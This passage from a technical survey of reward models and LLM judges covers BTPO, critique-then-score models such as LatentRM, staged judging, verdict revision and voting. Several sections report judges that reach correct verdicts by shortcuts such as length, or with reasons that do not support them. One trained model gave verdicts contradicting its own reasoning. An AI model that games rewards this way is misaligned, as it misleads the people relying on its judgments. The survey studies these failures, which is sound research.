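P(chosen preferred) = p(chosen) / (p(chosen) + p(rejected))

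This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = log p, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability. The difficulty is that each p is an average over more traces than anyone could generate, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) estimates the direction of the update from four traces per response, using two weights:

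pair weight = p(rejected) / (p(chosen) + p(rejected))

trace weight(i) = p(i) / (p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4))

Suppose the chosen response's four traces give "Yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.5, and the rejected response averages 0.3. The model then gives the correct order a probability of 0.625, and the pair weight is the remaining 0.375. If the rejected response had averaged 0.75, the pair weight would be 0.6, so the model would learn more from the pair. The chosen response's trace weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training favors higher-weight traces for the chosen response and disfavors them for the rejected response. It also adjusts the "Yes" probabilities directly.

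The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each trained separately for each of the three tasks, on 14,000 to 20,000 pairs:

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, no reasoning | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO, comparing two responses | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| GRPO, scoring each response | 58.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
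| BTPO | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

Feng and colleagues compared BTPO with the Bradley-Terry model on three tasks, using four base models. BTPO scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. The test sets have 784 to 1,000 pairs, so many of the individual gains are within the margin of error, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The weak GRPO results are harder to interpret. A judge that scores 50% on math after 16,000 training pairs has probably failed to train. Feng and colleagues did not first train the models to imitate reasoning traces, and they attribute the chance-level scores mostly to formatting errors. To rule out the missing warm-up as the cause, they tested the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had one, and it scored only 55.0% on math. However, their prompt for comparing responses omits RM-R1's instructions to write a rubric or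 solve the problem first. If they used that prompt in this test, it may have lowered RM-R1's score.

A better test of the objective removes the pair weight and keeps everything else. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 61.4% to 58.5% on instruction following, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on math. Feng and colleagues also gave an ordinary Bradley-Terry model reasoning traces written by the untrained Llama. Its accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on each task, so adding reasoning about a response to the input is not enough to produce BTPO's gains.

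### Whether the reasoning supports the verdict

All of these methods reward the verdict without directly rewarding the reasoning behind it. This is riskier for judging than for mathematics, because faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number but leads to the better of two responses about half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models almost never combined a correct answer with faulty reasoning on competition math problems, but on human-labeled pairs they often combined a correct verdict with a critique that didn't match the human one.

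GRPO discourages pure guessing. Suppose the model checks the responses in four of eight traces and reaches the right verdict each time, but guesses in the other four and is right twice. The six correct traces each get an advantage of +0.54 and the two incorrect ones get −1.62, so the guesses average −0.54 and become less common over many steps. However, GRPO does not discourage shortcuts that produce correct verdicts. If the longer response is usually the preferred one in the training data, judging by length can get as much reward as checking the facts.

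Bad reasoning is easy to miss when the verdict is right. Chen and colleagues illustrate RM-R1's judgment with two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage preferred a long list of symptoms because it was comprehensive. RM-R1 put accuracy first and preferred the other answer, partly on the grounds that "vision loss" is not typical of the disease. But retinal damage, a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease, can cause vision loss. RM-R1's objection is therefore doubtful at best, yet a reward for the correct verdict would reinforce it.

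In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of the reasons a judge gives for its verdict. They took pairs of responses for which human experts had explained their preferences and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the character limit." The judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model matches them to the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single vague remark can't cover several. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

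In one example, a user asked for ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred response B. The explanation from o3 included three of the experts' four points, among them that response A's ads were too long and never named the product. The explanation from the smaller o3-mini included none of them. It cited B's emoji and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but o3-mini didn't check their length.

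Across 19 models, the best recovered only about 40% of the points made by human experts. The two OpenAI models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". But that term usually refers to a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in the test suggests pretense. A low score doesn't mean that a model's unmatched reasons are wrong, since the model may identify a real flaw that the experts left out.

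Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on pairs like those in training and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons. A wrong verdict still earns nothing, and a right verdict earns more if the judge gives the experts' reasons and lists them early. Suppose the experts made four points, and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match three of them. At each match, the score takes the share of reasons so far that have matched, adds these shares up, and divides by the number of human points:

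(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.69

If the three matches had come third, fourth and fifth, the score would be 0.36. With this reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on pairs like those in training, but on creative writing it ended at 0.25, barely above where it started.

The judges also became more accurate than judges trained in the same way on verdicts alone:

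| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These gains are as large as many of the gains from adding reasoning. They are also better evidence than the rise in rationale consistency, because training targeted that consistency directly. Part of the improvement may come from the experts' explanations, which contain much more information about a pair than one-letter labels do. The method is also expensive to extend because people must write these explanations.

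A judge could settle on a verdict from surface cues and then list the reasons a human expert would give, without having used them. Testing for this requires changing the reasons and seeing whether the verdict changes too, as Yuan and colleagues did with LatentGRM's hidden states. Wang and colleagues did not run that experiment, but in one failed attempt they rewarded only the reasons, and the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

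## Writing a critique first and then computing a numerical score

Most judges trained with reinforcement learning state their verdicts as text. Another design keeps the written reasoning but replaces the written verdict with a numerical score, combining a generative reward model with a scalar one.

The model has two parts. A generator reads the prompt and one or more responses and writes a critique, which is written reasoning about the responses' strengths and weaknesses. A scalar model then reads the prompt, the responses and the critique, and its reward head outputs a number for each response:

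z = a critique sampled from P(z|x)

r = v · h(x, z)

Here x is the prompt with the responses, h(x, z) is the scalar model's internal representation after reading x and z, and v is the list of weights in the reward head. An ordinary scalar model computes r in the same way from x alone. In the train journey example, the critique might include the subtraction that gives 3 hours 35 minutes, so the scalar model would only have to compare each answer with that result. The two parts can share most of their layers or be separate models.

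### Advantages of a number over a written grade

Judges that write out a grade often give two responses the same one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges using a 10-point scale often gave preferred responses more than 8 and rejected ones only slightly less. A finer scale doesn't always reduce ties. Wang and colleagues, who studied judges' score distributions, replaced their nine-point scale with one from 1 to 99. When they took each judge's most likely grade as its score, Llama-3.1-8B's ties on RewardBench fell from 35% to 24% of pairs, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. A reward head can output any number, so exact ties are rare.

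A numerical score also lets training correct a judge in a known direction. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) points out that the usual loss for text treats grades as unrelated tokens. If the right grade is 5, a judge gets about the same penalty for writing 4 as for writing 1. Reinforcement learning can make a bad grade less likely, but it doesn't indicate whether the grade was too high or too low. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, with a gradient of size 1 − P(chosen preferred) on each score. This size is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 0.8 and 0.05 when it leads by 3. The gap between the scores also gives a probability that one response is preferred, which a written letter does not.

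Ties also matter when a policy learns from the scores, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check responses against rubrics, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. The policies trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts, so finer distinctions can be useful even without better judgments. However, the judges wrote these ratings as text, so the result supports finer scores in general rather than reward heads in particular.

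### Synthetic critiques

In May 2024, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested the simplest version, which takes its critiques from another model. They had six language models critique every response in 5,000 human-labeled pairs, added the critiques to the responses, and trained scalar reward models on the result. The same critic then wrote the critiques for the test. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four sections, with the strongest critic and the smallest one:

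| Starting model | No critiques | GPT-4 Turbo critiques | LLaMA2-7B-Chat critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 49.7% | 58.0% | 47.0% |
| Command-35B | 56.5% | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| Command R (35B) | 69.5% | 70.4% | 61.2% |

Critiques helped most when the critic was strong and the starting model was weak. Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, and critiques from five of the six critics made it less accurate.

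Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave better results than 200,000 without critiques. The figure depends on the critic. By the same method, a critique from Command R+ was worth about 18 pairs, and adding its critiques barely helped at 200,000 pairs. All but one of the models trained on 5,000 pairs also scored below 40% on the Chat section, which tests ordinary chat. That is worse than guessing, so some of the gain may come from helping models that had too little data.

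A bad critique can also mislead the judge that wrote it. When Zhang and colleagues used the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, policies did best, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons if the judge gave its verdict before its critique. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. But putting the verdict first also beat asking for no critique in seven of the eight comparisons. A critique can't change a verdict already written, so some of the difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

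### Critique-out-Loud and the training mismatch

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for an outside critic after training. They started from Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained each in three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
2. The model writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the teacher's.
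3. The model gets a reward head and trains on its own critiques, with a loss that adds the Bradley-Terry loss to a weighted loss for predicting the critique's text.

Writing a critique before scoring raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for the small model and 5.84 for the large one, compared with ordinary scalar models trained on the same pairs. When the reward models picked the best of 16 responses, the win rate of the chosen responses against those of a stronger model also rose, by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively. Averaging the score over up to 16 critiques raised accuracy only on the Reasoning section, by at most 0.70 points.

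The second step is essential because a reward head trained on the teacher's critiques learns to rely on critiques that usually catch the mistake. In use, it gets the model's own critiques, which miss more mistakes and sometimes praise the wrong answer. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second step, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the small model and 3.03 for the large one. The small model lost more than it had gained from writing critiques, so it did worse than it would have without them. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that take images, has a similar mismatch because its reward head trains on critiques based on human annotations but uses the model's own critiques after training.

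Some of the gain may come from what the teacher's critiques contain, since the ordinary scalar models learned only from its labels. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, did without a teacher. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write ten critiques of each response, each with a grade. They dropped pairs in which the average grades contradicted the human label, then had the same model pick the best critiques or summarize them. They also retrained the earlier methods on the same base model and preference pairs:

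| Method | RewardBench |
| --- | --- |
| Scalar model, no critiques | 86.4% |
| Synthetic critiques | 87.3% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 87.6% |
| Self-written critiques, summarized | 89.6% |
| Self-written critiques, best selected | 90.5% |

On this stronger base model, Critique-out-Loud's advantage over a scalar model shrank to 1.2 points. Selecting good critiques added more than writing them did.

Even when the reward head learns from critiques the model wrote itself, those critiques may differ from the ones the model writes in use, because in both methods the model writes them before the final stage of training, which changes it further. The generator also learns to imitate a fixed set of critiques, whether or not they help the reward head.

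### The objective of LatentRM

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, published by Sanwoo Lee, Clive Bai and colleagues in July 2026, introduces LatentRM, which addresses both problems by training the generator to write critiques that help the scalar model predict the preference label. It treats the critique as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the input and the label. Yu and colleagues had already described critiques this way, but they trained their generator by imitation.

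LatentRM's generator reads the prompt with all the responses. It writes a rubric, evaluates each response, and gives each one a written grade from 0 to 10. The scalar model starts as a copy of the generator, with a reward head in place of the output layer. It reads the prompt, the responses, and the generator's text, and computes each response's score at the token just before that response's written grade, so it can't copy the grade.

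The training labels are rankings of two or more responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings by treating them as a series of choices, first the best response overall and then the best of those that remain. For three responses with scores s1, s2 and s3, listed from best to worst,

P(ranking) = e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + e^s3) × e^s2 / (e^s2 + e^s3)

Scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 give 0.61 × 0.71, or about 0.44. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

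Let y be the labeled ranking. Ideally, training would maximize the log of its overall probability, which is an average over every critique the generator might write:

log P(y|x) = log Σ P(z|x) × P(y|x, z)

As with BTPO, the sum covers more critiques than anyone could generate. However, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

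log P(y|x) ≥ Σ P(z|x) × log P(y|x, z)

LatentRM maximizes the right-hand side, which is the expected log-likelihood of the ranking when critiques are drawn from the generator. This is easy to estimate by sampling critiques and averaging the log-likelihoods.

The two sides can differ substantially. In the train example, 70% of traces gave the correct response a probability of 0.98 and the other 30% gave it 0.04. The average probability is about 0.70, so the left-hand side is log 0.70, or −0.36. The right-hand side is 0.7 × log 0.98 + 0.3 × log 0.04, or −0.98. If every trace had led to a probability of 0.70, both sides would be −0.36. LatentRM's objective therefore penalizes confident mistakes after individual critiques, even when the average over critiques is reasonable. BTPO instead averages a response's scores over its traces before taking the logarithm.

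The standard derivation is more general: it allows the critiques to come from a second model that is given the label, and subtracts a penalty for how much they differ from the generator's. Lee, Bai and colleagues avoid the second model because it would take a lot of compute and, given the label, might produce a justification for any ranking. Using the generator's own critiques makes the penalty zero and leaves the objective above.

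### The two updates

At each training step, the generator writes eight critiques for every example, and both parts of LatentRM learn from them.

The scalar model learns by ordinary supervised training to give the labeled ranking a higher probability after each critique.

The generator learns by reinforcement. The reward for critique i is the log-likelihood that the scalar model gives the labeled ranking after reading it. The advantage is the same as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation:

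R(i) = log P(y|x, z(i))

advantage(i) = R(i) − mean

With four critiques instead of eight, the calculation might look like this:

| Probability of the labeled ranking | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | +0.37 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | +0.25 |
| 0.70 | −0.36 | +0.12 |
| 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.73 |

If this were a pair, a reward for correct verdicts would treat the top three critiques as equally good, whereas LatentRM reinforces the first about three times as strongly as the third. LatentRM can also learn from a pair that the scalar model gets right after every critique, as long as some critiques make the scalar model more confident than others.

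The generator and the scalar model learn from the same new critiques at every step, so the scalar model always trains on the generator's current output. However, a false critique can receive as high a reward as a sound one, as also happens with rewards for correct verdicts.

### Results on Qwen3-4B

Lee, Bai and colleagues compared LatentRM with three other reward models, all built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained on the same 43,201 examples from five datasets. The datasets covered general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and adversarial pairs. Before training, the researchers had discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could most easily predict from surface features of the text.

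The scalar baseline scores each response without reasoning. The generative baseline writes critiques and grades, and its reward during training is Kendall's tau, the share of response pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The multitask baseline trains its generator with that same reward but adds a scalar model that reads the critiques. The table also includes the generative model before training. Its first column shows Kendall's tau on held-out examples from the training datasets, and the others show accuracy on outside benchmarks:

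| Model | Held-out examples | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The scalar model clearly beat the generative one on data like its training data, but the generative model led by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that scalar models overfit to superficial cues. The RM-Bench results support this, since the scalar model scored 86.7% when the correct response had the more elaborate style and 61.6% when the incorrect one did. LatentRM scored 83.5% and 81.3% in the same two cases. But on PPE correctness, the scalar model was slightly ahead of the trained generative model, which did worse there than it had before training.

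Most of LatentRM's advantage on PPE comes from its reward head, not its new objective. Adding a scalar model to the generative one raised accuracy on PPE by 7.9 points, and switching from the multitask rewards to LatentRM's objective added 0.2. On RM-Bench, the same two changes added 0.4 and 1.1 points. Lee, Bai and colleagues tested the reward head more directly by training a scalar model on exactly the text a generative judge wrote before its grades. The scalar model's rankings were much more accurate than the written grades.

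LatentRM's gains over the scalar baseline are concentrated in math. On RM-Bench, it scored 90.9% in math, compared with 71.1% for the baseline, and 66.8% in code, compared with 65.0%. On PPE, it led by 16.6 points in math and 2.1 in code.

LatentRM did worse than the scalar model on the held-out safety pairs and on PPE's instruction-following pairs. On the safety pairs, its Kendall's tau was 0.850, against 0.929 for the scalar model, which means they ordered about 92.5% and 96.5% of pairs correctly. The two were nearly equal on RM-Bench's safety section. On the instruction-following pairs, LatentRM scored 55.4% and the scalar model 64.1%. The untrained generative model scored only 53.2% on these pairs, so LatentRM's objective is probably not the cause. The critiques may be bad at checking exact constraints, or the model may do worse when it reads many responses at once.

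### Whether the comparison isolates reasoning

Besides differing in reasoning, the scalar baseline scored each response alone while the other models read a prompt's responses together, which could matter a great deal. In RM-Bench, the correct and incorrect answers may differ by a single word, which is easier to notice side by side. Lee, Bai and colleagues merged each PPE prompt's five pairs into one list, so a judge could see several attempts at the same math problem. An answer that most attempts reach is more likely to be right, but a model that sees only one attempt can't use this agreement.

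Lee, Bai and colleagues did not include a scalar model that reads all the responses together but writes no critique, such as the one described in *You Only Judge Once*. Their results therefore show that reading the responses together and writing a critique beats scoring them separately, but not how much each change contributes.

Each result also comes from a single training run. LatentRM's 0.2-point lead over the multitask model on PPE is too small to mean anything, and another run might erase its 1.1-point lead on RM-Bench. The multitask model's training included a penalty for moving away from its starting point. LatentRM's published algorithm does not include this penalty, which could explain some of the difference in their scores.

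LatentRM's scalar model often ranked the best response above the worst even when the written grades tied them or reversed their order, and it did so more often than the multitask model's. Lee, Bai and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that the scalar model uses the reasoning in the critiques and not only the grades. However, the scalar model also reads the responses, so it could rank them correctly by ignoring a bad critique. Swapping in a different critique while keeping the responses the same would be a better test.

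### Training policies with LatentRM

Lee, Bai and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy, also starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps of GRPO. A larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts, with a correction for length. The table shows how often LatentRM's policy won:

| Opponent | Win rate of LatentRM's policy |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model, no further training | 56.9% |
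| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the generative model | 51.5% |
| Policy trained with the multitask model | 52.0% |

With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is about three points, so the last two results are consistent with no difference. The scalar model's policy did slightly worse against LatentRM's policy than the starting model did, which suggests that training with the scalar model improved the policy little or not at all. LatentRM's policy wrote the shortest responses of the four trained policies, so it did not win by writing more. It did worse than the multitask model's policy on safety and adversarial prompts.

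These prompts came from the same held-out data on which the scalar model had ranked responses better than the generative model. Yet the policy trained with the generative model did much better against LatentRM's policy than the one trained with the scalar model. Ranking a fixed set of responses well was evidently not enough to make the scalar model good for training a policy.

### A check on video

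DeScore, the video reward model from *Think, then Score* (May 2026), provides a cleaner test of adding reasoning, because its versions with and without reasoning both score one video at a time. It judges how well a generated video matches its text prompt. The model writes its reasoning, and a reward head then computes the score. The researchers trained it on 22,000 human-labeled pairs and tested it on 1,469 similar pairs and on VideoGen-Bench, an outside benchmark of 26,500 pairs:

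| Version | Similar pairs | VideoGen-Bench, without ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward head, no reasoning | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| Reward head with reasoning | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| Same, with reasoning randomly left out in training | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Written verdict, after reinforcement learning | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| Full DeScore, after reinforcement learning | 73.4% | 76.8% |

Adding reasoning raised accuracy by 2.7 points on similar pairs and 6.5 on VideoGen-Bench. Randomly leaving the reasoning out during training helped further by forcing the reward head to use the video as well. This may have been especially useful because the researchers had kept only the training critiques that agreed with the human labels, so critiques were more reliable in training than they would be in use.

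The comparison with written verdicts is less controlled, because the version that writes its verdict compares two videos at once and had extra training data. It still scored about five points lower than the full model on both tests.

DeScore also shows the mismatch arising in the opposite way from Critique-out-Loud. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning stage improved the reasoning but omitted the Bradley-Terry loss that keeps the reward head matched to the reasoning. Accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell from 67.2% before that stage to 64.8% after it.

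## Judging in stages, revising verdicts and taking votes

A judge generates much more text when it works in stages, revises a first verdict or takes votes. The fairest baseline is therefore a simpler procedure that generates just as much text, but few studies include one.

### Splitting the judgment into steps

A judge's explanation can contradict itself. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning*, give an example in which a model described a property as common to both responses, then counted it as a strength of only one and chose the wrong response. Their method, SC², tries to prevent this with a fixed series of steps:

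1. A model lists aspects to compare, such as accuracy and tone.
2. For each aspect, it writes what is true only of response A, only of response B, and of both. It does this eight times, which gives eight tables.
3. It compares the tables two at a time and keeps the more consistent one, until one table remains.
4. Another model uses that table to give the verdict.

For the train journey, the accuracy row should have "3 hours 35 minutes" under A and "4 hours 35 minutes" under B. A table that also listed "gives the correct time" as true of both would rank below a more consistent one.

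Yan and colleagues tested SC² on five sets of 249 to 291 pairs, covering summaries, dialogue and news search. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 picked the preferred summary 73.8% of the time with SC², compared with 66.4% when it answered directly, 68.8% when it reasoned first and 71.7% when it took a majority vote over eight reasoning traces. SC² beat the vote on all five sets with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. However, SC² used a second model, PaLM 2 Large, to write the tables, while the vote used only one model.

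Much of the gain comes from choosing among tables. With only one table, SC² was about as accurate as the simpler methods. In a test on 100 pairs, accuracy was 63% with a randomly chosen table and 71% with the winner of the step-3 tournament. Yan and colleagues also showed tables to annotators who had already picked a response. The winning tables tended to help them correct mistakes, while tables produced without the tournament sometimes misled them.

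In *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to work in steps like these. Their method, SyncPL, builds a tree for each training pair. The model proposes ten criteria, writes two rubrics for each, and uses each rubric twice to score both responses, which gives four pairs of scores per criterion.

Suppose the four pairs of accuracy scores, with A's first, are 9–3, 8–3, 9–4 and 5–6. Three of the four favor A, so SyncPL treats the last as an error. Most of the gaps are large, so accuracy moves toward the top of the list of criteria. If tone gets close scores, such as 6–7, it moves toward the bottom. DPO then trains the judge to put decisive criteria first and to avoid judgments that contradict the majority. A final version covers several criteria in one long piece of reasoning.

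The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 65.7% on RewardBench. Imitating reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model raised that to 79.3%, and SyncPL's final version reached 84.2%, so the larger model's reasoning accounts for most of the improvement. On two other sets of preference data, the final version scored lower than an ordinary scalar model with eight billion parameters: 77.8% against 79.3% on Auto-J, and 73.5% against 78.1% on MT-Bench.

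Before any of this training, Liang and colleagues had found that Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate when they combined its judgments on up to nine criteria. But each criterion adds another judgment, so part of that gain may have come from voting. Judgments on different criteria can also share the same errors. On chat data, 60% of the trained judge's errors came from preferring the shorter response. For example, when comparing answers to a question about who created Superman, it favored a one-sentence answer because the user had not asked for the details in the longer one.

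The judge can also start by answering the question itself, which reduced GPT-4's errors in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that the judge's accuracy then depends mainly on whether its own answer is right. A correct answer makes it much better at spotting incorrect responses, but an incorrect one can lead it to reject correct responses.

### Branch-and-Rethink

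In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that judges spread their attention over too many criteria. They used GPT-4o to sort an earlier judge's sentences by the criterion each one addressed. On 100 coding pairs, only about a quarter of the text from that judge, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, was about whether the code worked. Their own judge, Branch-and-Rethink, works in two turns.

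In the first turn, the judge reads the conversation and both responses. It chooses one to three abilities from a list of eight, such as logical reasoning, safety awareness and instruction adherence, and notes specific problems with each response. In the second turn, it rereads everything along with its notes and applies an order of priorities that depends on the task. For factual and technical questions, the order is correctness, process, then presentation. It then analyzes each response and names the winner.

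For the train journey, the model might choose computational precision in the first turn and note that the two responses give different times. In the second turn, it would do the subtraction and give the result more weight than B's friendlier tone. The second turn follows up on problems identified in the first rather than revising a verdict, since the first turn names no winner.

Jiao and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts and heavily penalizing any departure from the two-turn format. They also tested versions with parts removed. The table shows accuracy averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB:

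| Version | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First turn only | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Two turns, with a general instruction to re-evaluate | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Instructions for both turns combined in one turn | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Full method | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Removing the second turn lowers the score by about 2.5 points. Giving the judge all the instructions at once recovers 1.6 of those points, so the separate turn itself adds only about one point. A second turn without a specific focus does worse than a single turn with one, so the focus seems to matter more than the second turn.

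Accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three and four, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that repeated checking leads the judge to imagine errors. A single turn can do as well with different training. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from Qwen3-8B, the base model of the smaller Branch-and-Rethink judge. When it reasoned once before every verdict, it scored 91.9% on RewardBench and 88.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 91.0% and 85.0% for Branch-and-Rethink.

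An example from Jiao and colleagues also shows that the second turn can overlook the difference that matters. The judge compared two C++ programs from RM-Bench and found no critical errors in either. It then chose the one with a working main function over the one whose main function was commented out. RM-Bench pairs a correct program with an incorrect one, so the judge had probably missed the error and chosen based on presentation.

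### Revising a verdict

CAMEL, a judge introduced by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, does revise its verdicts. It first names a winner in a single token, then writes a reflection and gives a final verdict. (It can also skip the reflection when it is confident.)

A judge trained this way could learn to repeat its first verdict every time. To prevent that, Zhu and colleagues include each training pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B. One of these forced verdicts is always wrong, and the reward depends only on the final verdict, so the judge has to learn when to revise its first verdict.

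With 14 billion parameters, CAMEL averaged 76.8% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench when it gave only its first verdict, and 82.9% when it always reflected. The gain was 2.3 points on RewardBench, 9.4 on RM-Bench and 6.4 on JudgeBench. However, the first verdict involves no written reasoning, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of written reasoning over none. The eight-billion-parameter judge that Wu and colleagues trained reasons before naming a winner, and it averaged 84.2% on the same benchmarks.

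A net gain also conceals how many correct verdicts the judge spoiled. Let a be the accuracy of the first verdicts, f the share of wrong verdicts that revision fixes, and s the share of correct verdicts that it spoils. Then

gain = (1 − a) × f − a × s

CAMEL's first verdicts on RM-Bench were 74.8% accurate, and revising them raised accuracy by 9.4 points. That gain could come from correcting 37% of the wrong verdicts and leaving all the correct ones unchanged, or from correcting 52% of the wrong verdicts while making 5% of the correct ones wrong.

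Studies of preference judges seldom report both how often rechecking fixes wrong verdicts and how often it spoils correct ones, but studies of other tasks do. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check its own answers to difficult questions using chain-of-verification. The model fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers (f) and spoiled 7.5% of its correct ones (s). At those rates, checking would raise accuracy by 7.0 points for a model that starts at 70%, but lower it by 2.7 points for one that starts at 90%. The break-even starting accuracy is f / (f + s), or about 84%. The rates would probably change on an easier test, but the more accurate a judge already is, the fewer errors it has to fix and the more correct verdicts it can spoil.

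Newer models differ widely in how well they revise. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models whether errors in a simulation mattered for the conclusions drawn from it, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

Evidence that a verdict is doubtful doesn't show which way to change it. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) studied judges that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same case in different languages. Inconsistency made a judge more likely to reconsider, but did not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

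### The arithmetic of voting

Instead of reconsidering one judgment, a developer can sample several and take the majority. If each vote is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least three of five are correct is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.7, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%, so voting appears to be an easy way to gain 14 percentage points.

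But this assumes the judge is equally accurate on every pair. Suppose it is instead right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half. A single vote then averages 65%. The table compares the two cases:

| Votes | 70% on every pair | Easier half (90%) | Harder half (40%) | Average of the two halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
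| 5 | 83.7% | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 99.97% | 24.7% | 62.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Five votes add only 0.4 points on average, and eleven are less accurate than one. Voting moves the result for each pair toward the judge's most frequent verdict, right or wrong. With unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time. In this example, that share is lower than the accuracy of a single vote.

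Voting also makes a difference only when the verdicts vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran judges ten times on the same comparisons at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next token. Only 12.5% of comparisons on one benchmark and 13.5% on another changed verdict, so a vote over the ten runs would have had no effect on the rest. Reversing the order of the responses can also change a judge's verdict, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a significant gain from combining both orders for only one of 18 judges.

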